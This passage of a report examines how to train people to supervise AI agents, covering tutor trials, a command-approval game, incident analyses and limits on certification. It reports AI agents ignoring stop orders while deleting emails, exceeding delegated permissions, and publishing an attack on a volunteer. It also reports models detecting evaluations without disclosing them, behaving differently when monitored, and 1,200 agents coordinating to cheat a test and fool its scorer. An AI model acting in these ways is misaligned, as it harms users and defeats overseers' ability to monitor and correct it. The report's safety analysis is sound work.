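| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates, an unfamiliar technical topic | Same time limit, no AI | 7.2 points higher at once, 3.9 points higher a week later | Yes |

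The tutor's design probably explains part of the disagreement. Kestin's tutor revealed one step at a time and encouraged students to try each problem first, according to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*. It also had the correct solutions. The Turkish tutor with safeguards had solutions too and gave hints instead of answers, but it only avoided the harm. The trial's margin of error makes an exam benefit of more than about 7% unlikely. Of the trials in the table, this one also comes closest to a comparison with a written exercise, since the control group worked through the same problems without AI.

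The trial by Li and colleagues is the most encouraging because it covered 55 classes and measured results in ordinary exams. Eight classes used interactive simulations and eight used role-play, but the trial was too small to show which tools helped. Li and colleagues attribute the results to the instructors' freedom to design their own tools, which is plausible, but no group received a standard tool for comparison. An employer might still reasonably ask experienced supervisors to help design the exercises.

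### How hints can raise scores and reduce learning

Practice scores in the Turkish trial rose by 48% with the plain chatbot and 127% with the safeguarded tutor, but neither group did better on the exam. Practice scores earned with hints reflect the tutor's help as well as the learner's ability.

An earlier draft of the study, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, considers two explanations for the plain chatbot's harm. The more likely one is that students asked for answers and skipped the thinking that would have prepared them for the exam. The other is that the chatbot's mistakes misled them. It gave the right answer only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for one, but students did not do clearly worse on exam questions that matched the practice problems it got wrong most often. Students with the plain chatbot did not believe they had learned less, and those with the safeguarded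 tutor wrongly believed they had done better.

Other studies found similar gaps between practice with AI and work without it. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students with earlier access to AI help got higher homework scores in a course on mathematical proofs but did no better on the next exam, which they took without AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites three experiments in which AI help improved people's results but left them less persistent and less successful when they then had to work alone. Contractor and Reyes found that gains faded among students who had ChatGPT do their writing, but that group had only about seven students, who had chosen to use it that way.

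The wrong hint could do the hardest part of a supervisor's job for the learner, which is deciding what needs checking. Suppose the tutor in the invoice exercise asks, "Have you compared this account number with the contract?" The learner makes the comparison and stops the payment, but the tutor has already decided that this invoice needs checking. At work, the learner will have to decide that alone.

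If a tutor gives hints only when something is wrong, learners may start to take the absence of a hint as a sign that everything is fine, which would train them to make omission errors. Saving most help for the review would be safer. Beginners who need hints during a run should get them on harmless actions too, and should get fewer as they improve. Only runs without hints should count towards their score.

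### Why students are an imperfect guide to supervisors

These trials mostly taught school and university subjects. A student taking the GRE knows that every question needs an answer, and nearly every question has an agreed one, whereas a supervisor has to notice which of several hundred actions to question. None of the trials in the table measured a false block rate or tested whether people still apply what they learned after months of approving harmless actions. The trials also don't show that busy employees would use a tutor voluntarily, since Kestin's students had scheduled sessions monitored over Zoom.

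Surgical training is a closer comparison because the tutor works inside a simulator. In a 2022 trial, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, an AI tutor's feedback improved medical students' performance in a simulated tumour removal. All but one of its 23 students said they would prefer to learn from both the AI and an expert. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviews that trial and two others. The largest, with 124 students, found no significant difference between AI and human tutors.

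*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combined four studies and found a small advantage for AI in skill ratings, but rated the certainty of the evidence as low. The AI groups also reported more unnecessary mental effort. Surgical simulators can measure parts of a trainee's performance directly, whereas the quality of a supervisor's decision to approve an agent's action depends on what the supervisor knew and could have checked.

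Evidence from adults at work is mixed, and it concerns AI assistants more than tutors. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library scored substantially worse on a later test taken without AI. In another study they cite, using an AI drafting assistant helped senior patent lawyers do better work later without it, but did not help junior ones do so. If supervisors are similar, the beginners who most need a tutor may also be the most likely to become dependent on it.

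### Putting limits on a generative tutor

Restricting what a tutor can teach can reduce its errors. *Cyberagents* (Hornung, Marasinghe Arachchige and colleagues, 2026) describes CyberAGENTS, a cybersecurity game that divides the tutor's work among four AI agents. One sets challenges, one gives hints, one assesses answers and one awards points. Written rules specify when each agent may act and the form of its output.

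CyberAGENTS also has two maps of its subject. The first arranges topics by difficulty and prerequisite, so that a beginner doesn't get an expert's challenge. The second lists types of things, such as tools, attacks and defences, and how they can be related, such as a defence countering an attack. The software checks challenges, hints and feedback against the second map before the learner sees them, and prompts the model again if something doesn't fit.

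Twenty-four undergraduates tried the game for 5 to 15 minutes. They rated its realism 4.2 out of 5 and their trust in its feedback 3.9, but the fit of its difficulty only 3.1. An AI judge also gave the game higher marks than a version without the maps and some other expert-designed parts, such as 4.5 against 3.8 for staying grounded in cybersecurity. But Hornung and colleagues did not test what the students learned, and the Turkish students' false confidence is a reason not to rely on surveys. The second map could also miss the errors that matter most here, because it can be used to reject a statement that confuses a tool with an attack, but not to check whether a particular script is safe in a particular company's project.

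Generative tutors need to be checked after release as well as before. Tripathi and Kapralos point out that experts can't read every scenario in advance, the way they can with a traditional training game, because the tutor generates each scenario when a learner starts it. They recommend testing the system on simulated learners, having experts monitor real sessions, and auditing the system for as long as it is in use. They also found little large-scale evidence that AI-enabled training games produce lasting gains or skills that transfer.

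A company could avoid much of this work by having the model write, say, 200 scenarios in advance. Experts could correct or discard the bad ones, and the tutor could choose from those that remain to suit each learner. Learners would lose exercises written specifically for them, but a person would have checked every answer.

### When the right answer depends on missing information

Experts can't always give a single answer, either. In the browser game about approving an agent's commands, some commands labelled as threats and some labelled as harmless could have gone in the other category. Players argued about them in Wirbelwind's *Continue?* (2026), the discussion thread where the game's creator introduced it.

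| Command | The game's answer | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Display the settings file of the user's command line | Dangerous | Whether the file contains passwords or access keys |
| Change where the project downloads software packages | Harmless | Whether the new source is really the company's, and whether the task requires the change |
| Stop every process using a particular network port | Harmless | Whether only the stalled server is using it, or the user's browser is too |
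| Run the project's "build" script | Harmless | What the script contains, and whether the agent has changed it |

The settings file divided players most evenly, with 45.9% approving the request, according to scalex.dev. Some developers keep access keys in this file, while others publish the file. The build script is risky for a different reason. An agent may be able to edit files without approval and then ask permission to run an innocent-looking command that uses them, scalex.dev notes.

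Suppose a quarter of a company's developers keep passwords in their settings files. A tutor that marks every approval of the first command as a mistake would be wrong about the other three-quarters and would teach them to block harmless work. If it marked every approval of the build script as correct, it would teach the more dangerous rule that a familiar name makes a command safe. A fluent explanation would make either rule more convincing. A more capable model would not help, because neither the tutor nor the learner has seen the file that contains the missing fact.

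One player noticed that the game seemed to treat stopping the processes as safe because the agent had said it was. A supervisor who learned from this to take an agent's word that an action is safe would be worse off than one who had never played.

Expert review would catch some of these problems. Two or three people who know the work could answer each question separately, without seeing the tutor's answer, and any disagreement would show that the question needed more detail. Someone also has to make the corrections. Less than a day after the game launched, Wirbelwind agreed to reclassify the change of download source as a threat, but scalex.dev's later write-up still listed it as benign.

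Learners can also raise objections, but they are not reliable judges. In the trial by Northcutt and colleagues, students disputed about 11% of one AI tutor's answers to mathematics practice problems. Some of the disputed answers may have been right, and students may have accepted some wrong ones. A "dispute this answer" button is useful if it sends the question to an expert, but not if it only asks the tutor to justify its answer.

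Another remedy is to accept "not enough information" as an answer. The learner should also have to name the missing fact and say where to find it, or the answer becomes an easy way to avoid deciding. For the build script, a good response would be to open the script and see whether the agent had edited it. The learner could then be shown the file and make a final decision. Each check should take a little time, as it would at work, so that learners don't investigate every harmless command.

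The third remedy is to let the environment, rather than the tutor, determine the outcome. The designer can put a fake password in one copy of the settings file and leave it out of another. When the learner approves the command, the software records whether the password was exposed, and the tutor explains the result. Practising with both versions would teach the learner to look at the file instead of memorising the command.

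But a good outcome doesn't always mean a good decision. A learner who approves a script without reading it has been careless, even if it happens to be the safe copy. The score should therefore depend on whether the decision made sense given what the learner knew and could have checked. The outcome should serve as evidence of what the command did.

### A tutor made by the agent's maker

A company that sells an agent could also supply the tutor that teaches people to supervise it. It would have a commercial reason to encourage confidence in the agent and to focus on failures that outsiders cause. For example, it might prefer an exercise in which a criminal hides instructions in an invoice to one in which the agent deletes a database while trying to help, because a failure that is the agent's own fault is worse for sales. If something went wrong later, the company could also blame the supervisor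 for not following the course.

A tutor may share the agent's blind spots even if everyone involved is honest. Anthropic's automatic screening sometimes misjudged what a user had agreed to, and a tutor built on a similar model might make the same mistake and mark a learner wrong for refusing. Northcutt and colleagues found that AI tutors from the same company had similar teaching habits, and suggested that shared training practices may be the reason. The study measured habits such as asking students to explain their thinking, so it doesn't show that models from the same company also make the same errors about safety.

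The best argument for having an agent's maker train its supervisors is that the maker knows the agent's failures better than anyone else. It can see incidents across many customers, test new versions before release and update exercises quickly. Makers also sometimes publish unflattering results. Anthropic disclosed how often its screening missed overreaching actions, and scalex.dev cites an internal phishing campaign at Anthropic in which 24 of 25 attempts to steal credentials succeeded. An outside trainer would have struggled to obtain either figure.

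The maker's knowledge of its agent is a good reason to involve it in the training, but it should not choose the scenarios or approve the answers. The employer or an independent trainer could do that, using the maker's records of failures and near misses. A tutor based on another company's model would reduce the risk of shared errors, although two models can still make the same mistake. The final test should include failures that customers and outside researchers found, because the maker may have missed some problems or preferred not to teach them.

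## Can practice prepare people for decisions with real and lasting consequences?

A learner who approves a fraudulent payment in an exercise loses points and the tutor can rewind the run, but a supervisor who does so at work may lose the money for good. A simulation's fidelity is how closely it matches the real task in the respects that matter for learning. An exercise can look just like a supervisor's job, but what the supervisor stands to lose is much harder to copy.

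A designer can easily add some of the pressure of real work to a simulation, such as a deadline, other tasks, and a simulated manager who keeps asking why refunds are late. But nobody can make learners fear for a company's data when they know the data is fake. They may be careless because nothing is at stake, or unusually careful because someone is scoring them. Better simulations can reduce this difference from real work but probably can't eliminate it. New supervisors could get the experience that simulations lack by making real decisions with small consequences, such as approving refunds under $20 that a colleague can still reverse.

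### Knowledge of the field

A simulation also can't quickly give people years of knowledge about the work itself. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) recorded how much that knowledge contributed in a real laboratory. One scientist directed a team of AI agents at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. The agents worked for more than 50 hours over three sessions, controlling the instrument, analysing how tiny crystals scattered the X-rays, and choosing where to measure next.

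The researchers kept every message, then used AI models to work out who made each error and who caught it. The table counts the errors they traced to an agent.

| Session | Agent errors that someone caught | Caught by the scientist | Caught by the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 77 | 15 (19%) | 62 |
| Second | 137 | 12 (9%) | 125 |
| Third | 121 | 26 (21%) | 95 |

The count leaves out errors that nobody caught, so these percentages are not catch rates. Many of the errors were minor, and about a third or more of all corrections changed someone's belief but required no repair. Still, the agents clearly did most of the checking. They also caught 19 of the scientist's 21 recorded errors, including a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten.

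The scientist caught fewer problems, but some would have been hard to find from the logs. In the third session, the scientist had asked for measurements as close together as 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed that setting. The scientist then saw on a plot that the points were still 0.05 mm apart, because the setting was correct but had no effect. Another time, the scientist noticed that the agents had drifted towards measuring the wrong type of crystal packing. Luthra and colleagues suggest that agents and people complement each other, since the agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs while the scientist judged whether the results made physical sense.

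This case involved one scientist at one instrument, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The plot is the useful part for training, because an exercise could show it to a learner and test whether they notice the spacing. A learner who misses it probably needs more training in X-ray science. Better simulation can therefore reveal missing knowledge more easily than it can make up for it.

### What went wrong in 695 incidents

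Trainers can plant only the failures they have thought of, but records of real incidents can suggest others. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest analysis of how failures arise between people and agents. It identifies 12 overlapping kinds of failure in 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026, selected from 3,754 records in two public databases.

A sample of 280 records that the search had passed over contained 23 more relevant incidents, all of which fitted the 12 kinds of failure. This is encouraging for trainers because it suggests that the broad kinds recur. But each kind is very broad. "Boundary violation" covers both an agent that bought a dozen eggs for about $31 when a journalist had asked it only to find cheap ones, and an agent that published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. Practice with the first would not necessarily prepare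 anyone for the second, given how narrowly the AutoCAMS students learned. Better simulation can add a new failure soon after it happens, but only once someone has suffered it and noticed it.

Three of the 12 kinds are most relevant to what a supervisor could have done. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues classify as high autonomy, the agent led the work while people only delegated, approved or observed. In many of the remaining 453 incidents, such as those involving companion chatbots, nobody was supervising an agent in this report's sense.

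| What happened | All 695 incidents | The 242 high-autonomy incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the failure before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 38 (16%) |
| The failure was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it | 60 | 54 (22%) |
| Someone tried to stop the agent or hand control to a person, and it didn't work | 42 | 17 (7%) |

The case for training is strongest for failures that nobody noticed. In one, a Lovable coding agent reversed the logic of a login check, so it blocked authorised users and admitted unauthorised ones. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. A developer who had practised testing a login page as a stranger might well have caught the flaw.

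Faster reactions would have done little in the cases where there was no time to intervene. An agent at a financial firm exported 45,000 customer records after a request that looked like routine administration, and the log recorded the export only after the data had gone. Practising in a simulation that runs at the same speed can't make anyone fast enough to stop such an export. In this case and the PocketOS deletion, which belongs to the same group, the time to act was before the run, when someone set the agent's permissions.

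A director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent begin to mass-delete a Gmail inbox and used a phone to tell it repeatedly to stop. The agent continued until the director reached a computer and ended the program, by which time it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Practice at stopping an agent might have helped if it taught people to set up a method that does not depend on the agent's cooperation, such as ending the program or cancelling its password, and to test that method before starting. More practice at spotting trouble would not have helped, because the director had already noticed the problem.

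Nobody can calculate from these records what share of failures better-trained supervisors would have prevented. The databases reflect what journalists reported, and when a supervisor stops a failure in time, there is usually no incident to record. For a sense of scale, if training had prevented half of the unnoticed high-autonomy failures and no others, that would have been 19 of the 242 incidents, or about 8%.

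Teaching people to set permissions might have prevented more. In 91 of the 242 incidents, the agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated, and in 28, permission given for one purpose spread to others. But the training has to reach the right person. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the usual two-person approval, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Training a second approver would not have prevented this, because Kiro was not required to ask one.

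### When to step in

Supervisors who have time to intervene must still decide whether they should, because agents correct many of their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs containing 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725 of those errors without help. In one example, an agent looking for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake one step later and soon returned to the airline's site.

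Agents recovered from 55% of errors in a set of desktop and browser tasks and 33% in a separate set of web tasks. Recovery typically took two or three steps, though the slowest took 78. In the desktop and browser tasks, at least half of the recoveries whose timing was clear came within two steps. A supervisor who waited two steps before intervening in those tasks would therefore have seen the agent recover from roughly a quarter or more of its errors.

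Whether waiting is wise depends on what could happen in the meantime. Suppose that interrupting costs *I*, that the agent has a chance *r* of fixing the error while the supervisor waits, and that the expected damage during the wait is *L*. Interrupting now costs *I*. Waiting costs *L*, plus the interruption if the agent has not recovered, or *L* + (1 − *r*)*I*. Waiting is therefore cheaper when

*L* < *rI*

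If an interruption loses ten minutes of work and *r* is a quarter, it is worth waiting as long as the expected damage is less than two and a half minutes of work. Waiting clearly makes sense when the agent has put text in the wrong box, but not when a command might delete customer records, because the records would stay lost even if the agent noticed its mistake.

Duan and colleagues did not test any interventions, so their study can't show that patient supervisors get better results. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, but just 18% of those in which they recovered from only some. Still, exercises should include harmless errors that the agent will fix, or learners will learn to interrupt at every slip. Canale and Soulis's repair score would suit these exercises because it penalises needless interruptions.

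How patient a supervisor should be depends on the agent. On tasks where all three models compared made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 44% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64%. A supervisor who had learned on the older model would probably interrupt the newer one too often. The agent's settings also matter. In the second X-ray session, the lead agent had a smaller working memory and had to condense its record of the work 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other sessions. The other agents corrected many of its statements about their work, and Luthra and colleagues think the smaller memory may be the reason.

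Better simulation could remove much of this problem. A company can run its exercises on each new version of an agent before staff use it, see which failures have changed, and ask supervisors to repeat only the affected parts. This takes staff time with every release, and supervisors will still have habits to unlearn.

### Practice partners that suspect a test

A trainer would want to run the new agent live to keep an exercise current, but the agent may recognise that it is in an exercise. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

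AISI's later work on newer models, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), concludes that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them, according to a Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A training exercise looks a lot like a test because its suppliers are invented and its problems arise at convenient times. If the agent behaves more carefully in the exercise than it does at work, learners will trust it too much. It might instead treat the fake company as a game and take more risks, and then learners would trust it too little. Either could happen without the agent intending to deceive the learner.

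More realistic simulations would help, but a trainer could not be sure they had worked, because an agent may suspect a test without saying so. Scripted failures avoid this problem, as do recordings of real work, in which the agent had less reason to suspect a test. But recordings go out of date, so a trainer has to choose between recordings of an older agent behaving naturally and simulations with a newer agent that may not be.

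The same research raises a doubt about teaching people to supervise agents by reading their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Previously tested models could do this only for problems that would take up to about six minutes. Supervisors have less reasoning to read when an agent can do more of it without writing it down.

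### More agents than anyone can watch

Some failures are spread across too many agents for one person to follow. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents working in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. Over several days, they coordinated efforts to cheat on a test and fool its scoring system. They also hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

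If one person could follow ten agents, the company would have needed 120 people, and each would have seen only a small part of what was happening. Even reconstructing the events afterwards required specialists. The three outside investigators (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days to form an independent understanding of the agents' behaviour.

These agents were taking a test, not doing jobs for individual supervisors, so the incident is weak evidence of how trained supervisors perform. It is relevant because of its scale, since better simulation can't enable one person to read 1,200 logs. Software has to compare activity across agents and restrict how they communicate, and people have to decide what to do when the software raises an alarm.

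A team can practise that decision in an exercise. Its members could receive a few ambiguous alerts from different departments and have to work out whether they are connected, who has the authority to stop every agent, and how to preserve the logs. The exercise would be more like a fire drill than a lesson in reviewing commands.

### Skid courses and overconfidence

Training can also do harm if it leads people to take more risks. The best-known cautionary example comes from courses that teach drivers to control a skidding car.

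*Phase 2 in the Driver Education* (Glad, 1988) measured accident risk after several types of driver training in Norway. In the second phase of training, a slippery-road course raised the risk for a couple of years, while a course on driving in the dark lowered it. Both effects appeared only among men, and similar courses in the first phase had no effect. Christensen and Glad (1996) later studied a slippery-road course for drivers of heavy vehicles in three ways. All three pointed to a higher accident risk after the course, but only one result was statistically significant.

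Evidence from elsewhere is less alarming. Finland made skid training compulsory in 1990, and *Does increased confidence among novice drivers imply decrease safety* describes a survey sent to 41,000 new drivers, half of whom got their licences the year before the change. About three-quarters replied, and the survey found no effect on accidents on slippery roads. International Fleet World's *IRF paper outlines adverse effects of skid training* reports that crashes rose in Finland too, but this survey does not support that claim. In a Norwegian trial of a course tailored to different types of driver, Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg (2008) found no significant effect on accidents or confidence, but with 169 students they could have detected only a very large change in accidents.

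Skid courses therefore seem to have done little good, and some probably did harm. *How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?*, from the Dutch road safety research institute SWOV, attributes this to overconfidence. The courses are too short to make difficult, sometimes counterintuitive manoeuvres automatic, but drivers leave believing they have mastered them and take more risks. This explanation is plausible, but accident figures alone can't confirm it.

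Skid courses also show that even very realistic practice can leave out earlier decisions. A course can use a real car on a slippery surface, but it doesn't include the decision to drive fast on an icy road because the driver is late. Similarly, an exercise that begins when an agent is already misbehaving leaves out the decision to give it the job.

Certified supervisors could make the same mistake by delegating more, or delegating riskier work. The earlier example of a team that went from 500 tasks a month to 800 assumed that its catch rate stayed the same. If a course instead raises the rate from *c*₁ to *c*₂, and the tasks are otherwise similar, the benefit disappears once the amount of delegated work grows by a factor of

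(1 − *c*₁) / (1 − *c*₂)

If practice raises the share of failures a supervisor catches from 60% to 70%, the share missed falls from 40% to 30%. A supervisor who then delegates a third more work (0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.33) lets through as many failures as before. This can happen even if the supervisor isn't overconfident, because a manager may see the certificate and assign them more agents.

No published study appears to have followed certified supervisors to see whether this happens. There are only hints, such as the interface that made people more confident in wrong answers without helping them catch more errors. The driving studies are a reason to measure what and how much people delegate after a course, as well as how many failures they catch.

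### Learning when not to delegate

Advocates of practice can reply that skid courses taught the wrong skill. *Training Drivers To Have The Insight To Avoid Emergency Situations* (2017), a paper from the International Road Federation, recommends replacing emergency manoeuvres in courses for new drivers with calibration, so that drivers learn to judge their own limits and detect hazards before they become emergencies. Glad's result for driving in the dark gives this reply some support if that course worked by showing drivers how little they could see, but the published summary doesn't give a reason for the result.

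For supervisors, the exercise would start before the agent begins work. The learner would receive a series of tasks and decide whether to delegate each one, delegate it with limits, or refuse. Issuing small refunds might be fine with a spending cap. Deleting old customer records might be acceptable only after someone has made and tested a backup. A learner who knows nothing about fruit flies should pass an analysis of the flies' movements to someone who knows the subject.

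In some runs, the agent should do its damage faster than anyone could react, so that learners can succeed only by limiting its permissions beforehand or refusing the task. Other tasks should be safe to delegate, because a learner who refuses everything has not learned to judge which tasks are safe. Learners should also estimate how many failures they caught before they see the results. Someone who guesses nine out of ten but caught five learns that they overestimated how well they were supervising, which a score alone might not teach them.

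This reply is reasonable but untested with people who supervise AI agents. A trial would have to record which tasks people delegated in the months after the exercise, because they could answer cautiously during it and then return to their old habits at work.

### What a completed exercise should allow

Someone who stops all 20 planted failures in an exercise could still have a true catch rate as low as 86%, because a person with that rate would get a perfect score about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 99% of failures, they would have to catch about 300 in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to similar failures under the same conditions.

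An employer could reasonably treat a completed exercise as a learner's permit, with limits like these:

| | The exercise can justify | It should not justify |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Supervising the version and tools used in practice | Supervising a new version without a fresh check |
| Subject | Work the person already understands | Judging results in an unfamiliar field |
| Actions | Reversible actions, with a colleague reviewing the early ones | Sole approval of large payments or permanent deletions |
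| Workload | About as many agents as in the exercise | More agents, or fewer technical safeguards |

The permit should expire after a fixed period, or earlier if the agent changes substantially. The person can earn wider authority through a record of real work that someone else has checked. For irreversible actions, the company should still require backups, narrow permissions and a second approver, however high the person's score.

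The certificate should also give supervisors the right to refuse to delegate a task they have learned is unsafe to delegate, because otherwise it mainly gives the employer someone to blame. A supervisor needs to be able to tell a manager about the danger without being penalised for the delay.
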